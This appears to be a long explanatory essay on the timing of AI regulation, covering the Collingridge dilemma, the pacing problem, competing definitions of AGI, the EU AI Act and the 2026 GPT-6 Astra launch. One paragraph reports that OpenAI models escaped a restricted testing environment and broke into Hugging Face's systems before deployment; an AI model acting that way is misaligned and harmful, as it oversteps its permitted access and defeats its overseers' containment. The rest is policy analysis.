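# Whether to regulate AI now or wait for artificial general intelligence

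## The choice between regulating now and waiting

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that otherwise require human judgment or learning, such as reading a medical scan, translating a letter or writing a computer program. Legislatures began passing laws about it in the late 2010s, and politicians, companies and scholars have argued about when to regulate ever since. Some would write few new rules until far more general systems exist, because they think nobody can yet tell what those rules should say. Others want rules for the software that already screens job applicants and helps the police. A third group worries mostly about machines that nobody has built yet and would ban them in advance.

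Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks, such as scoring loan applications. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though experts do not agree on a single definition. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across most of those tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots are general-purpose AI, which means one model can do many different jobs without being rebuilt for each. How close the best of these models come to AGI depends on which definition of AGI is used.

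### What a regulation can attach to

Most early American AI laws regulated particular uses of AI. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) lists several, including a 2019 Illinois law that requires consent before AI evaluates a first-round job interview and a New York rule that requires bias audits of hiring software. Laws like these apply regardless of the kind of program used.

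A law can instead apply to a model, regardless of what its buyers do with it. Legislators often decide which models to cover by setting a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the law applies. A law can also apply to a company. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion piece, proposes that the handful of firms training the largest models should publish safety protocols, report critical incidents promptly and protect whistleblowers, while everyone else should be subject only to existing laws.

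Governments also have to choose when in a product's life the law applies. Bryan and Teodoridis, who teach at business schools, count three options: restrict in advance, for instance by banning a use or a line of research; pull a product from the market after release; or make firms pay for the harm they cause. In principle any of these can push companies toward the same behavior, but in practice the choice depends on how much the regulator knows. Regulators have to foresee a harm to ban its cause in advance, while a court applying liability only has to recognize the harm afterwards. Bryan and Teodoridis would therefore keep advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. But liability works only if someone is left to sue and the defendant can pay.

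### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the best-known explanation of why regulation is hard to time. He argued that while a technology is new, a government can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. The harms show up once people have built the technology into their work and habits, and by then changing it is slow and expensive.

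Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* illustrates this with the car. In 1906 a British Royal Commission studied the risks of motor vehicles, and the main danger it found was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and efforts to cut those emissions meet economic and political resistance. Parliament could have imposed almost any rule on the few cars in use in 1906, but it had no reason then to think about carbon dioxide.

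Collingridge did not think his dilemma made control hopeless, though writers on AI, who cite it constantly, sometimes write as though it did. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite him far more than they engage with him, and they return to his remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they never depend on just one. He preferred designs that still perform tolerably after a mistake, and systems of many small units over a few enormous ones. These measures all limit the consequences of a wrong decision. Chesterman agrees that reversible decisions hold more promise than forecasts, but notes the "barn door" problem of acting when it is already too late.

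*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviewed forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found the dilemma real but much less disabling than its bleakest version. Countries started cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, and they succeeded because scientists could trace the pollutants, even when the machines emitting them were new. Control was less successful when the mechanism of harm was itself new, when the danger depended on how people responded to the technology, or when the technology's capabilities were diffuse and loosely defined.

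AI seems to include both kinds of case. A loan program that rejects people because of their race does a harm already described in discrimination law, though by new means. A model that can do a large share of office work looks more like the hard cases. In the article, cleaning up later counts as a success only if nature does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

### The pacing problem

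A related idea is the "pacing problem," a name that Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses for technology's tendency to move faster than governance and regulation (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he had already written that this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. According to the writer Larry Downes, the cause is that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

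The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, for example, ran to more than 100 pages in early 2021 but did not contain the words "large language model" or "generative," as Bryan and Teodoridis point out. ChatGPT came out less than two years later. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents thought AI would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade, though one objected that the lag between regulation and innovation is "an old argument and not universally true." About a third thought the Act's risk-based approach would probably hold up as general-purpose systems improved, about a quarter thought it would not, and 43% chose the middle option.

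The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma need different remedies. Faster lawmaking helps with the pacing problem, because a slow parliament can fall behind even a technology that everybody understands. It does not resolve the uncertainty in the Collingridge dilemma, because a parliament that legislates quickly still would not know what a new technology was going to do.

Some writers conclude that governments should stop trying to close the gap. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that the best response to a widening gap is often to wait and see where problems arise, because a regulator who waits can still act later with better information. An article in Lawfare argues that premature rules do more damage than continued study, since legal mistakes are hard to correct. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that new technology does not usually require new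 law because general doctrines such as contract are abstract enough to cover most inventions. However, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, which is when Collingridge expected change to become expensive.

Laws can become entrenched too. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that lawmakers need not choose between a bad early rule and a lost chance to regulate, because legislatures can amend the laws they pass. But they concede that institutions favor stability, so rules tend to persist even after the evidence has changed. This concession is important because if laws become hard to change in the way technologies do, both sides of the timing debate can cite Collingridge in support.

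### Which systems, and when

Whether governments should regulate AI yet involves two questions: which systems the law should cover and when it should start. A person can, without contradiction, favor regulating superintelligence now and never regulating hiring software, or the reverse.

The EU's difficulty was arguably in deciding which systems to regulate. Its draft dealt with deployed uses of AI. Leicht recounts in *A Moving Target* that the field then shifted toward powerful general-purpose models, and legislators added a last-minute provision with compute thresholds and duties before deployment. A draft written a year later with the same targets would have had the same gap.

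AI regulation can have several targets, including techniques and capabilities. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who doubts that bans on AI techniques do much good, because the techniques are dual-use or do not correspond to an identifiable harm. Red lines have worked better historically, but someone has to specify the harm they are meant to prevent. Maas would instead target capabilities, meaning what a system can do. Legislators can describe a capability before any machine has it, so they can write rules for AGI in advance.

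### Four positions

Taken together, the two questions produce four main positions, with plenty of people standing somewhere in between.

The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Regulation* (2019) makes the plainest case for passing no new rules until AGI arrives. It argued that narrow AI raises no new issues, because if society wanted to limit what a program is used for, the law would already do so regardless of how the task is done. General AI might eventually deserve new rules, but it was too far off to need them yet. The paper came out nearly four years before ChatGPT, and its claim that general AI was far off has held up less well than its claim about existing law.

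Others have since defended waiting without tying it to AGI. The economist John Cochrane said on the Cato Institute's *AI: Must We Act Now?* in 2026 that governments should react to harms "in real time if and when they occur." Rubio (2023), then a US senator, wrote that "we have to know what game we're playing" before writing its rules, but he made exceptions for technology transfers to foreign adversaries and perhaps for labeling AI-generated content.

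People who want to regulate current uses of AI without waiting tend to base their case on rights. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) argues that companies keep deploying AI in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, where society may notice the bad effects only after significant harm. It interprets Collingridge as advocating early rules that adapt to new evidence. Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now defend the same position in political debates. When the European Commission announced in late 2025 that it would revise the AI Act, parts of which had not yet come into force, these groups warned that the changes could expose Europeans to serious risks.

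Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asks governments to ban superintelligence now, before it exists, "instead of waiting for another warning shot." The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) draws the line earlier, proposing in *How to not build AGI* a way to stop anyone from building AGI. Neither ban would apply to less advanced systems such as loan-scoring programs. In 2023 Chesterman wrote that no major jurisdiction had backed a ban on general AI research, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because the research might move abroad. By September 2026 lawmakers in the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, though the bills were still a long way from becoming law.

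The remaining option is to pass a law now whose duties begin only when a stated condition is met, such as a developer training a model above a compute threshold or a model passing a certain test. Such a law needs a workable trigger. In its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls thresholds, the most familiar kind of trigger, useful and necessary, if imperfect. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is also arbitrary, but governments still set speed limits. LawAI also wants lawmakers to update the thresholds over time. However, its comments defend thresholds in general and not specifically laws that lie dormant until a model crosses one.

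### What "waiting" can mean

People who say "wait" may have quite different policies in mind, and the costs land on different people.

People who favor waiting may mean that the government should do nothing. Cochrane comes close to this view, comparing AI to early aviation, which was dangerous until people made it safe as problems came up. Doing nothing leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime, and the government later has to deal with an established industry. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, in The Regulatory Review, liken this to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

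People who favor waiting often mean that existing law should govern AI in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection powers, product recalls and court cases on algorithmic discrimination. Australia's Productivity Commission takes a similar position in *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate AI*, though it expects approval processes for vehicles, machinery and medical equipment to need changes. This kind of waiting leaves people with some protection, but also with gaps and uncertainty. *Architecture Without an Architect?* points out that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and that traffic law in many places makes it a crime to leave a car unattended, a rule that doesn't fit driverless cars well. Companies also have to guess how a court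 will apply an old rule to a new product.

Waiting can also mean gathering evidence before regulating. In July 2026, hundreds of economists and technology leaders signed a statement, quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), urging policymakers to act now both to understand the economics of powerful AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" around it. Cochrane, speaking to the Cato Institute, replied that economists already study little else, and that nobody should steer a technology they admit they do not understand. Research alone costs little, but companies hold some of the evidence regulators would want, such as records of accidents and near misses, and Chesterman describes transparency as a necessary precursor to effective regulation. Getting that evidence may require a reporting law, so a government that wants to gather evidence before regulating may still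 have to legislate now.

In the United States, calls to wait are often calls for Congress to stop the states from legislating. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues for a pause on new state AI laws, because a patchwork of hasty rules would raise compliance costs and keep smaller firms out of the market. The R Street Institute has suggested a "learning period moratorium" that would limit new federal mandates as well as state ones. In March 2026 the White House published a national framework of recommendations for Congress. Some experts criticized it for stepping on states' rights, according to AlterNet's *Trump targets 'wrong villain'*.

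A moratorium like this may save companies a lot of money, but it is also an early law, made with the same limited knowledge as any other. It stops states from trying out rules, which would have provided some of the evidence that the pause was meant to allow time to gather. If a serious harm appears during the moratorium, a state must persuade Congress before it can pass a new AI law in response.

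## What narrow, general and superintelligent AI mean

Waiting for AGI before regulating only works if someone can tell when AGI has arrived. People usually divide AI into three levels (narrow, general and superintelligent) and treat the second as a threshold that some future system will cross. Researchers define that threshold in several ways, and a few doubt that anyone can define it at all.

### Where the three terms come from

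Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence," in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can do almost any work that would otherwise need a human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel's book, which took Legg's phrase as its title, set an easier standard than Gubrud's. A system needed some self-understanding and self-control, and had to be able to solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve problems it had not known about when its makers built it, but it did not have to match people at most tasks.

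Discussions of "superintelligence" usually cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. US bills on the subject use their own wording. "Narrow AI" mostly means any AI that is not general.

The terms "narrow", "general" and "superintelligent" don't form a single scale because they mix two measurements, how many things a system can do and how well it does them. "Narrow" describes only the first, so a program that plays chess badly and one that beats every grandmaster are equally narrow. "Superintelligent" describes both breadth and skill, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) means breadth at roughly human skill. None of the three terms fits a system that does hundreds of things, some brilliantly and some worse than a child would, which fairly describes the language models people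 have been using since 2023.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that measures performance and generality separately. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them as defining generality by the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance.

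Performance runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5. Level 1 is "Emerging." A Level 2 "Competent" system performs as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, a Level 3 "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a Level 4 "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A Level 5 "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality has two values. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

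The grid can classify systems that are hard to place on the ladder. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI." *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI." Most older ideas of AGI correspond to the next level up, "Competent AGI."

Having only two values for generality is the grid's weak point. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized it for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels based on how many tasks, and how varied, a system has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) made a similar repair by adding a "Broad" column between narrow and general, and placed current language models somewhere between broad and general. A regulator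 would also run into a more practical problem. "Most tasks" means nothing until somebody writes down the tasks, and whoever writes the list can move a system up or down a level by deciding how much plumbing or poetry to put in it. (Plumbing would be out, since the grid excludes physical work, but this only shows how much depends on the list.)

### Scoring a model against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The paper tries to settle which abilities this requires by taking a list from psychology, and it tests for them with the kinds of tasks psychologists give to people. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims made for language models.

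The tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century of analyzing test results. The authors take ten abilities from it and give each one 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving stored knowledge accurately
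- vision
- hearing
- speed

A system that passes everything scores 100%, which is AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

The totals hide large differences between abilities. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nine points out of ten for general knowledge. It earned three for speed and none for storing long-term memories, because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. If the score were the weakest ability instead of the sum, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie at zero. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system with a 90% score and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is one choice among many and that their example tests are in English.

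Developers often make up for a model's missing memory by feeding it enormous amounts of text each time it runs. "A Definition of AGI" calls this workaround a "capability contortion" that creates an illusion of generality. This may be the right attitude for a scientist studying minds, but it is less obviously right for a regulator, who has to worry about what a product can do, whether or not it relies on a workaround.

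Later scores are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, has forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He made this prediction in an essay with Laura Hiscott, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

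Google DeepMind published its own testing plan, by Burnell and colleagues, in March 2026. They also list ten abilities, but a different ten, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They would give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education, then report what percentage of people the system beats on each ability. They do not say which profile of scores would count as AGI, and they show only hypothetical profiles because good tests do not yet exist for several of the abilities.

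Two other common definitions of AGI draw little on psychology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, defines it as a system that could learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that definitions of AGI do not all measure the same thing. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, and he could not judge it under the economic family without data on whether machines were replacing workers. He did all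 the scoring himself, and some of his evidence is already old. When he wrote, the best 2025 entry in ARC Prize's competition had solved 24% of its private puzzles. But newer results do not undermine his main point, because a higher score on a learning test still does not show how many jobs a system can do.

### General-purpose AI, the category in between

The European Union's AI Act avoids the argument about AGI by using the term "general-purpose AI model" instead. It defines this as a model that shows "significant generality," is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks," and can be built into many different products, however its maker sells it. The Act treats training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which a language model learns by filling in missing words, as typical of these models but doesn't require it.

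This definition does not compare models with people, so a model can qualify even if it is slower than an adult, more forgetful and prone to inventing facts. GPT-4 could write in many styles, describe pictures and debug computer code, so it was not narrow, but its AGI Score of 27% put it far from AGI. It belongs to a fourth category, which the three-step scheme leaves out. This category has a lower limit but no upper limit, so an AGI would also count as a general-purpose model. In practice, the models that companies have sold since 2023 fall between narrow AI and AGI, and most of the current argument about regulation concerns them.

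This omission seriously weakens some arguments for waiting. The American Action Forum's 2019 case against new rules recognized only narrow and general AI, but ChatGPT fit neither category. A legislator who uses only those two categories must treat a chatbot as either a narrow tool, like a loan-scoring program, or a human-level mind, and will probably write a poor rule either way.

The EU definition is also problematic because "significant," "competently" and "wide range" are matters of judgment. This is one reason legislators use numbers such as compute thresholds.

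### Why rules for narrow systems fit general-purpose models badly

Before ChatGPT, policymakers had spent years developing tools for regulating AI in hiring, credit, housing and public benefits. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) ask which of those tools still work. They sort systems by how developers build them. A developer of task-specific AI chooses one task and trains a system to reproduce the known answers in a set of examples. Developers of general-purpose AI train a model with no particular task in mind, and other people find uses for it later.

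Legislators often blur narrow and general AI. A New Mexico bill covers systems that generate "content," which suggests chatbots, but it would require disclosure of who owns the datasets and which factors in the data led to each output. That is feasible for a credit model with forty inputs but practically impossible for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

Wang and her co-authors identify four differences that matter for law. The first is that a general-purpose model is a poor target for a rule. Task-specific systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person. They raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, so one law can cover them. A language model can also screen tenants, but the same model writes children's stories, drafts contracts and finds software bugs. These uses have little in common except technical facts about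 the model, such as its size and the computation used to train it. Wang and her co-authors describe rules written at that level as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance."

General-purpose models are also much harder to evaluate, and the usual audits fail on them. To audit a conventional hiring program, an evaluator runs it on past applications that were not used to train it and whose outcomes are known, counts its errors, and checks whether it rejects women or Black applicants more often than others. This works because the program has one job, so the evaluator knows what to measure and which kinds of input to expect, and a second evaluator with the same data will get the same result.

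None of that holds for a bare language model. It has no single use, so evaluators test broad capabilities such as reasoning, usually with multiple-choice questions, but the results often fail to predict how the model will behave in a workplace. Its behavior also changes with the instructions a customer writes and with fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. A model can therefore appear fair in laboratory tests and still discriminate when an employer uses it to review résumés. The paper criticizes California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, because the bill would have required developers to assess a model's potential for critical harm before anyone knew how people would use it.

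An auditor can still test the finished hiring product, because the model, instructions and résumés are together used for a single task. The results will apply to that configuration, and will probably remain valid until someone changes the model or the prompt.

The remaining two differences concern who is involved. General-purpose models have brought in areas of law that earlier systems rarely touched, including copyright in what a model produces, defamation by chatbots that invent facts, voice-cloning fraud, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Each area has its own doctrines and experts, and experts in fair use don't usually understand pathogens. There are also more companies between the original developer and the eventual harm. One firm trains the model, another adapts it, a third builds it into an app and a fourth uses the app. Courts generally hold people liable for harms they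 could have foreseen, and the first firm may not have foreseen much. Product law can divide blame between the maker of a part and the maker of the whole, but this assumes that a judge can still distinguish the part from the whole, which is harder when fine-tuning has changed the part itself. The paper does not excuse the big developers on these grounds, because a handful of them supply everyone else and keep control over the most important components.

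They mainly advise regulating uses and consequences and mostly leaving the technology alone. Rules tied to a technology go out of date, and companies find ways around them. When the EU restricted crops altered by recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that the rules did not cover and that may be no safer.

### When there is no use to regulate

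This advice works well for the hiring filter but much less well for catastrophes. A rule about uses restrains people willing to follow rules, and someone who wants a language model's help in making a pathogen will not report that use to a regulator. Finding the use unlawful after a pandemic would not undo the harm. The developer is the one party the government can reliably reach, and the best time to do so is before release.

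An AI model can also cause serious harm before it is deployed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a restricted testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Fried recalls in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). No customer had deployed those models. A law that covered only deployed uses, such as hiring, lending and medicine, would have imposed no requirements before the break-in, although ordinary computer-crime and liability law could apply afterwards.

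Wang and colleagues concede much of this. They accept rules aimed at the technology as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They compare AI that could cause catastrophes to nuclear power, which governments regulate without waiting for a meltdown. But they also write that it is nearly impossible to put a precise probability on such catastrophes. That makes their test hard to pass when it matters most, because a government would have to show that a rule's benefits outweigh its costs while having very little idea how likely the harm is.

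Their partial answer is to control the other things an attacker needs. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials and a laboratory as well as instructions, so governments can screen orders for DNA and license the people who handle dangerous organisms. This seems sensible for biology, but it helps less with cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer and an internet connection.

OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against regulating AI only by its uses. Fried reports that the company delayed GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model might reach its "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and then limited the most powerful of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It found this risk by testing the model before the public had used it. Model-level tests may be bad at finding discrimination in an office nobody has described yet, but they seem able to detect at least some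 dangerous skills. The best reading of the paper is probably that most rules should target uses, with an exception for a short list of capabilities.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The dispute over definitions became front-page news on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

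Brockman's full remarks were vaguer than the headlines. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept." According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified but added, "I think we're there." Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived."

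Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports only that Altman almost said this. In either account, the heads of the company most identified with AGI disagreed that September about whether the term was worth using.

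The evidence people cited most was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments where the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness.

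Which of the two scores matters depends on the question. The lower one comes closer to measuring the model alone. But customers use a model with its memory and tools, and Burnell and colleagues had argued six months earlier that evaluators should therefore test the whole system, even though a model's apparent intelligence then depends on those additions. A regulator asking what Astra could do in the world would want the higher score, though both were extraordinary.

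Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence, adapting to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole. He was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's other description of AGI, AI "generally smarter than humans," because it doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. She also objected to defining AGI by economically valuable work, because the value of work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Johnson concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, but that argument would equally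 prevent anyone from concluding that it hadn't.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The results it lists for Astra are as uneven as GPT-5's profile was. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. Whether this counts as human-level depends on how much weight a person gives to advanced mathematics relative to office work.

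The announcement had no legal effect, since neither the US government's review of Astra nor the European Commission's powers to evaluate models depended on whether anyone called the model AGI. Constantin notes that the US review, which took place before release, was voluntary and expressly not a form of approval, and the Commission's powers begin only once a model is on the market.

### Four systems under seven definitions

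Four examples show how much the choice of definition matters: a modern chess engine, a model that predicts protein shapes, a hiring filter an employer built on a language model, and GPT-6 Astra working as an agent (software that carries out tasks on a computer by itself).

| Definition | Chess engine | Protein-structure model | Hiring filter | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step scheme | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Disputed |
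| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, narrow | Superhuman, narrow | Narrow as a product, Emerging AGI or higher as a model | Emerging AGI or higher |
| AGI Score | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% as a product, 57% if the model is GPT-5 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI | Unclear without evidence on most jobs |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI | Near-perfect on one test, unproven in general |
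| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Usually not general-purpose | A product built on a general-purpose model | General-purpose |
| How developers built it | Task-specific | Task-specific | General-purpose | General-purpose |

A chess engine is clearly narrow AI. It can beat any human at chess, but it doesn't meet any definition of AGI or superintelligence because it can do nothing else.

The protein model is classified in nearly the same way, but two of the definitions fit it poorly. The Levels grid compares a system with skilled adults, and no adult can work out a protein's shape just by looking at its sequence, so "superhuman" is true but not very informative. Wang and colleagues treat task-specific systems as tools for making decisions, which fits lending and hiring but hardly fits biology. Training method doesn't reliably show whether a system is narrow or general either, since developers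 can use self-supervision, the characteristic technique of general-purpose AI, to build a system for one task.

People disagree most about the hiring filter, even though it is the most ordinary of the four products. They call it narrow if they judge it by its task and general-purpose if they judge it by the model inside. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that a general-purpose model remains one after fine-tuning for a single prediction task. Both descriptions matter under the EU's AI Act, which has duties for the model's maker and separate rules for risky uses such as hiring. If a law covered only "narrow AI", a company could argue that its filter was general, and a law that covered only AGI would not apply to the filter at all.

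Astra is clearly a general-purpose model under the EU definition. Nearly everything else about its classification is unsettled, and more test results would settle only some of it. A full AGI Score and an economic study would answer different questions, and nobody has a rule for what to conclude if the results conflict.

### What "wait for AGI" would mean

As OpenAI's president, Brockman, uses the term, AGI has already arrived. Anyone who accepts his usage, and who said before September 2026 that rules should follow the arrival of AGI, should support writing them now.

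OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The best evidence that such systems exist would come from employers replacing workers on a large scale, so legislators who waited for it would act after much of the disruption the law was meant to manage. They might be later still because employers can be slow to adopt a system that already outperforms their staff.

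The AGI Score sets a clearer threshold, 100%, and Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028. But the score adds up abilities and does not measure danger. Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI that they think could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI," which can engineer and produce new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI," which can plan and carry out attacks on power grids or banks. A system with no long-term memory and poor hearing would score below 100% but could conceivably do either, and a government that waited for 100% would have no new rules to cover it.

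Lawmakers who used the Levels grid would wait for "Competent AGI," and to tell whether it had arrived they would need a list of tasks and many skilled adults willing to take the tests. If they used ARC Prize's definition and tied their plans to its latest benchmark, they could wait indefinitely, because the foundation follows good scientific practice and replaces the benchmark with a harder one as models catch up. If they instead chose the EU's category as their starting point, the wait ended years ago, when models like GPT-4 came out.

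Under every definition of AGI, loan-scoring programs and most other narrow systems would stay outside the new rules permanently. Some people who favor waiting would be happy with that, because they think existing law is enough. But the decision to leave narrow AI out of the rules is separate from the decision to wait.

There may be no clear moment to wait for. 吴 reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend smoothly into existing growth, so that people may be unable to find the turning point even afterwards. The first system to meet a given definition of AGI could also spend months inside a company before anyone outside had a chance to test it. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that the proposed proof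 came from a more capable internal model, and that OpenAI used Astra only to formalize and verify the proof.

Someone would also have to decide whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones argues that governments should examine who wrote a definition, who certifies that a system meets it and who profits from the answer, as they would with a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. When OpenAI announced the AGI era in September 2026, the announcement had no legal consequences and was good publicity. If it had triggered licensing and inspections, Brockman might well have described AGI as much less clearly defined.

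## The argument for waiting

People who want governments to hold off on new AI rules give several reasons, and few of them give all the reasons at once. Put together at its strongest, their argument has five premises:

1. Existing law covers most of the harms of narrow AI.
2. Lawmakers will know much more about general systems when those systems are closer.
3. Rules written early will miss their target and be hard to remove.
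4. Early rules slow useful work and favor rivals abroad.
5. There will be time to act when general systems arrive.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should want to wait. Premise 5 is the least discussed but probably deserves the most attention. Someone could accept the first four and still want a law on general AI now, because better information doesn't help a legislature that receives it too late.

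Most versions of the argument need only some of the premises. The case against new rules for hiring software relies on premise 1, and perhaps partly on premise 4, but requires no opinion about AGI. The case for postponing rules for AGI relies on premises 2 and 5, and depends little on how well existing law handles loan-scoring programs.

### The 2016 reports and the American Action Forum

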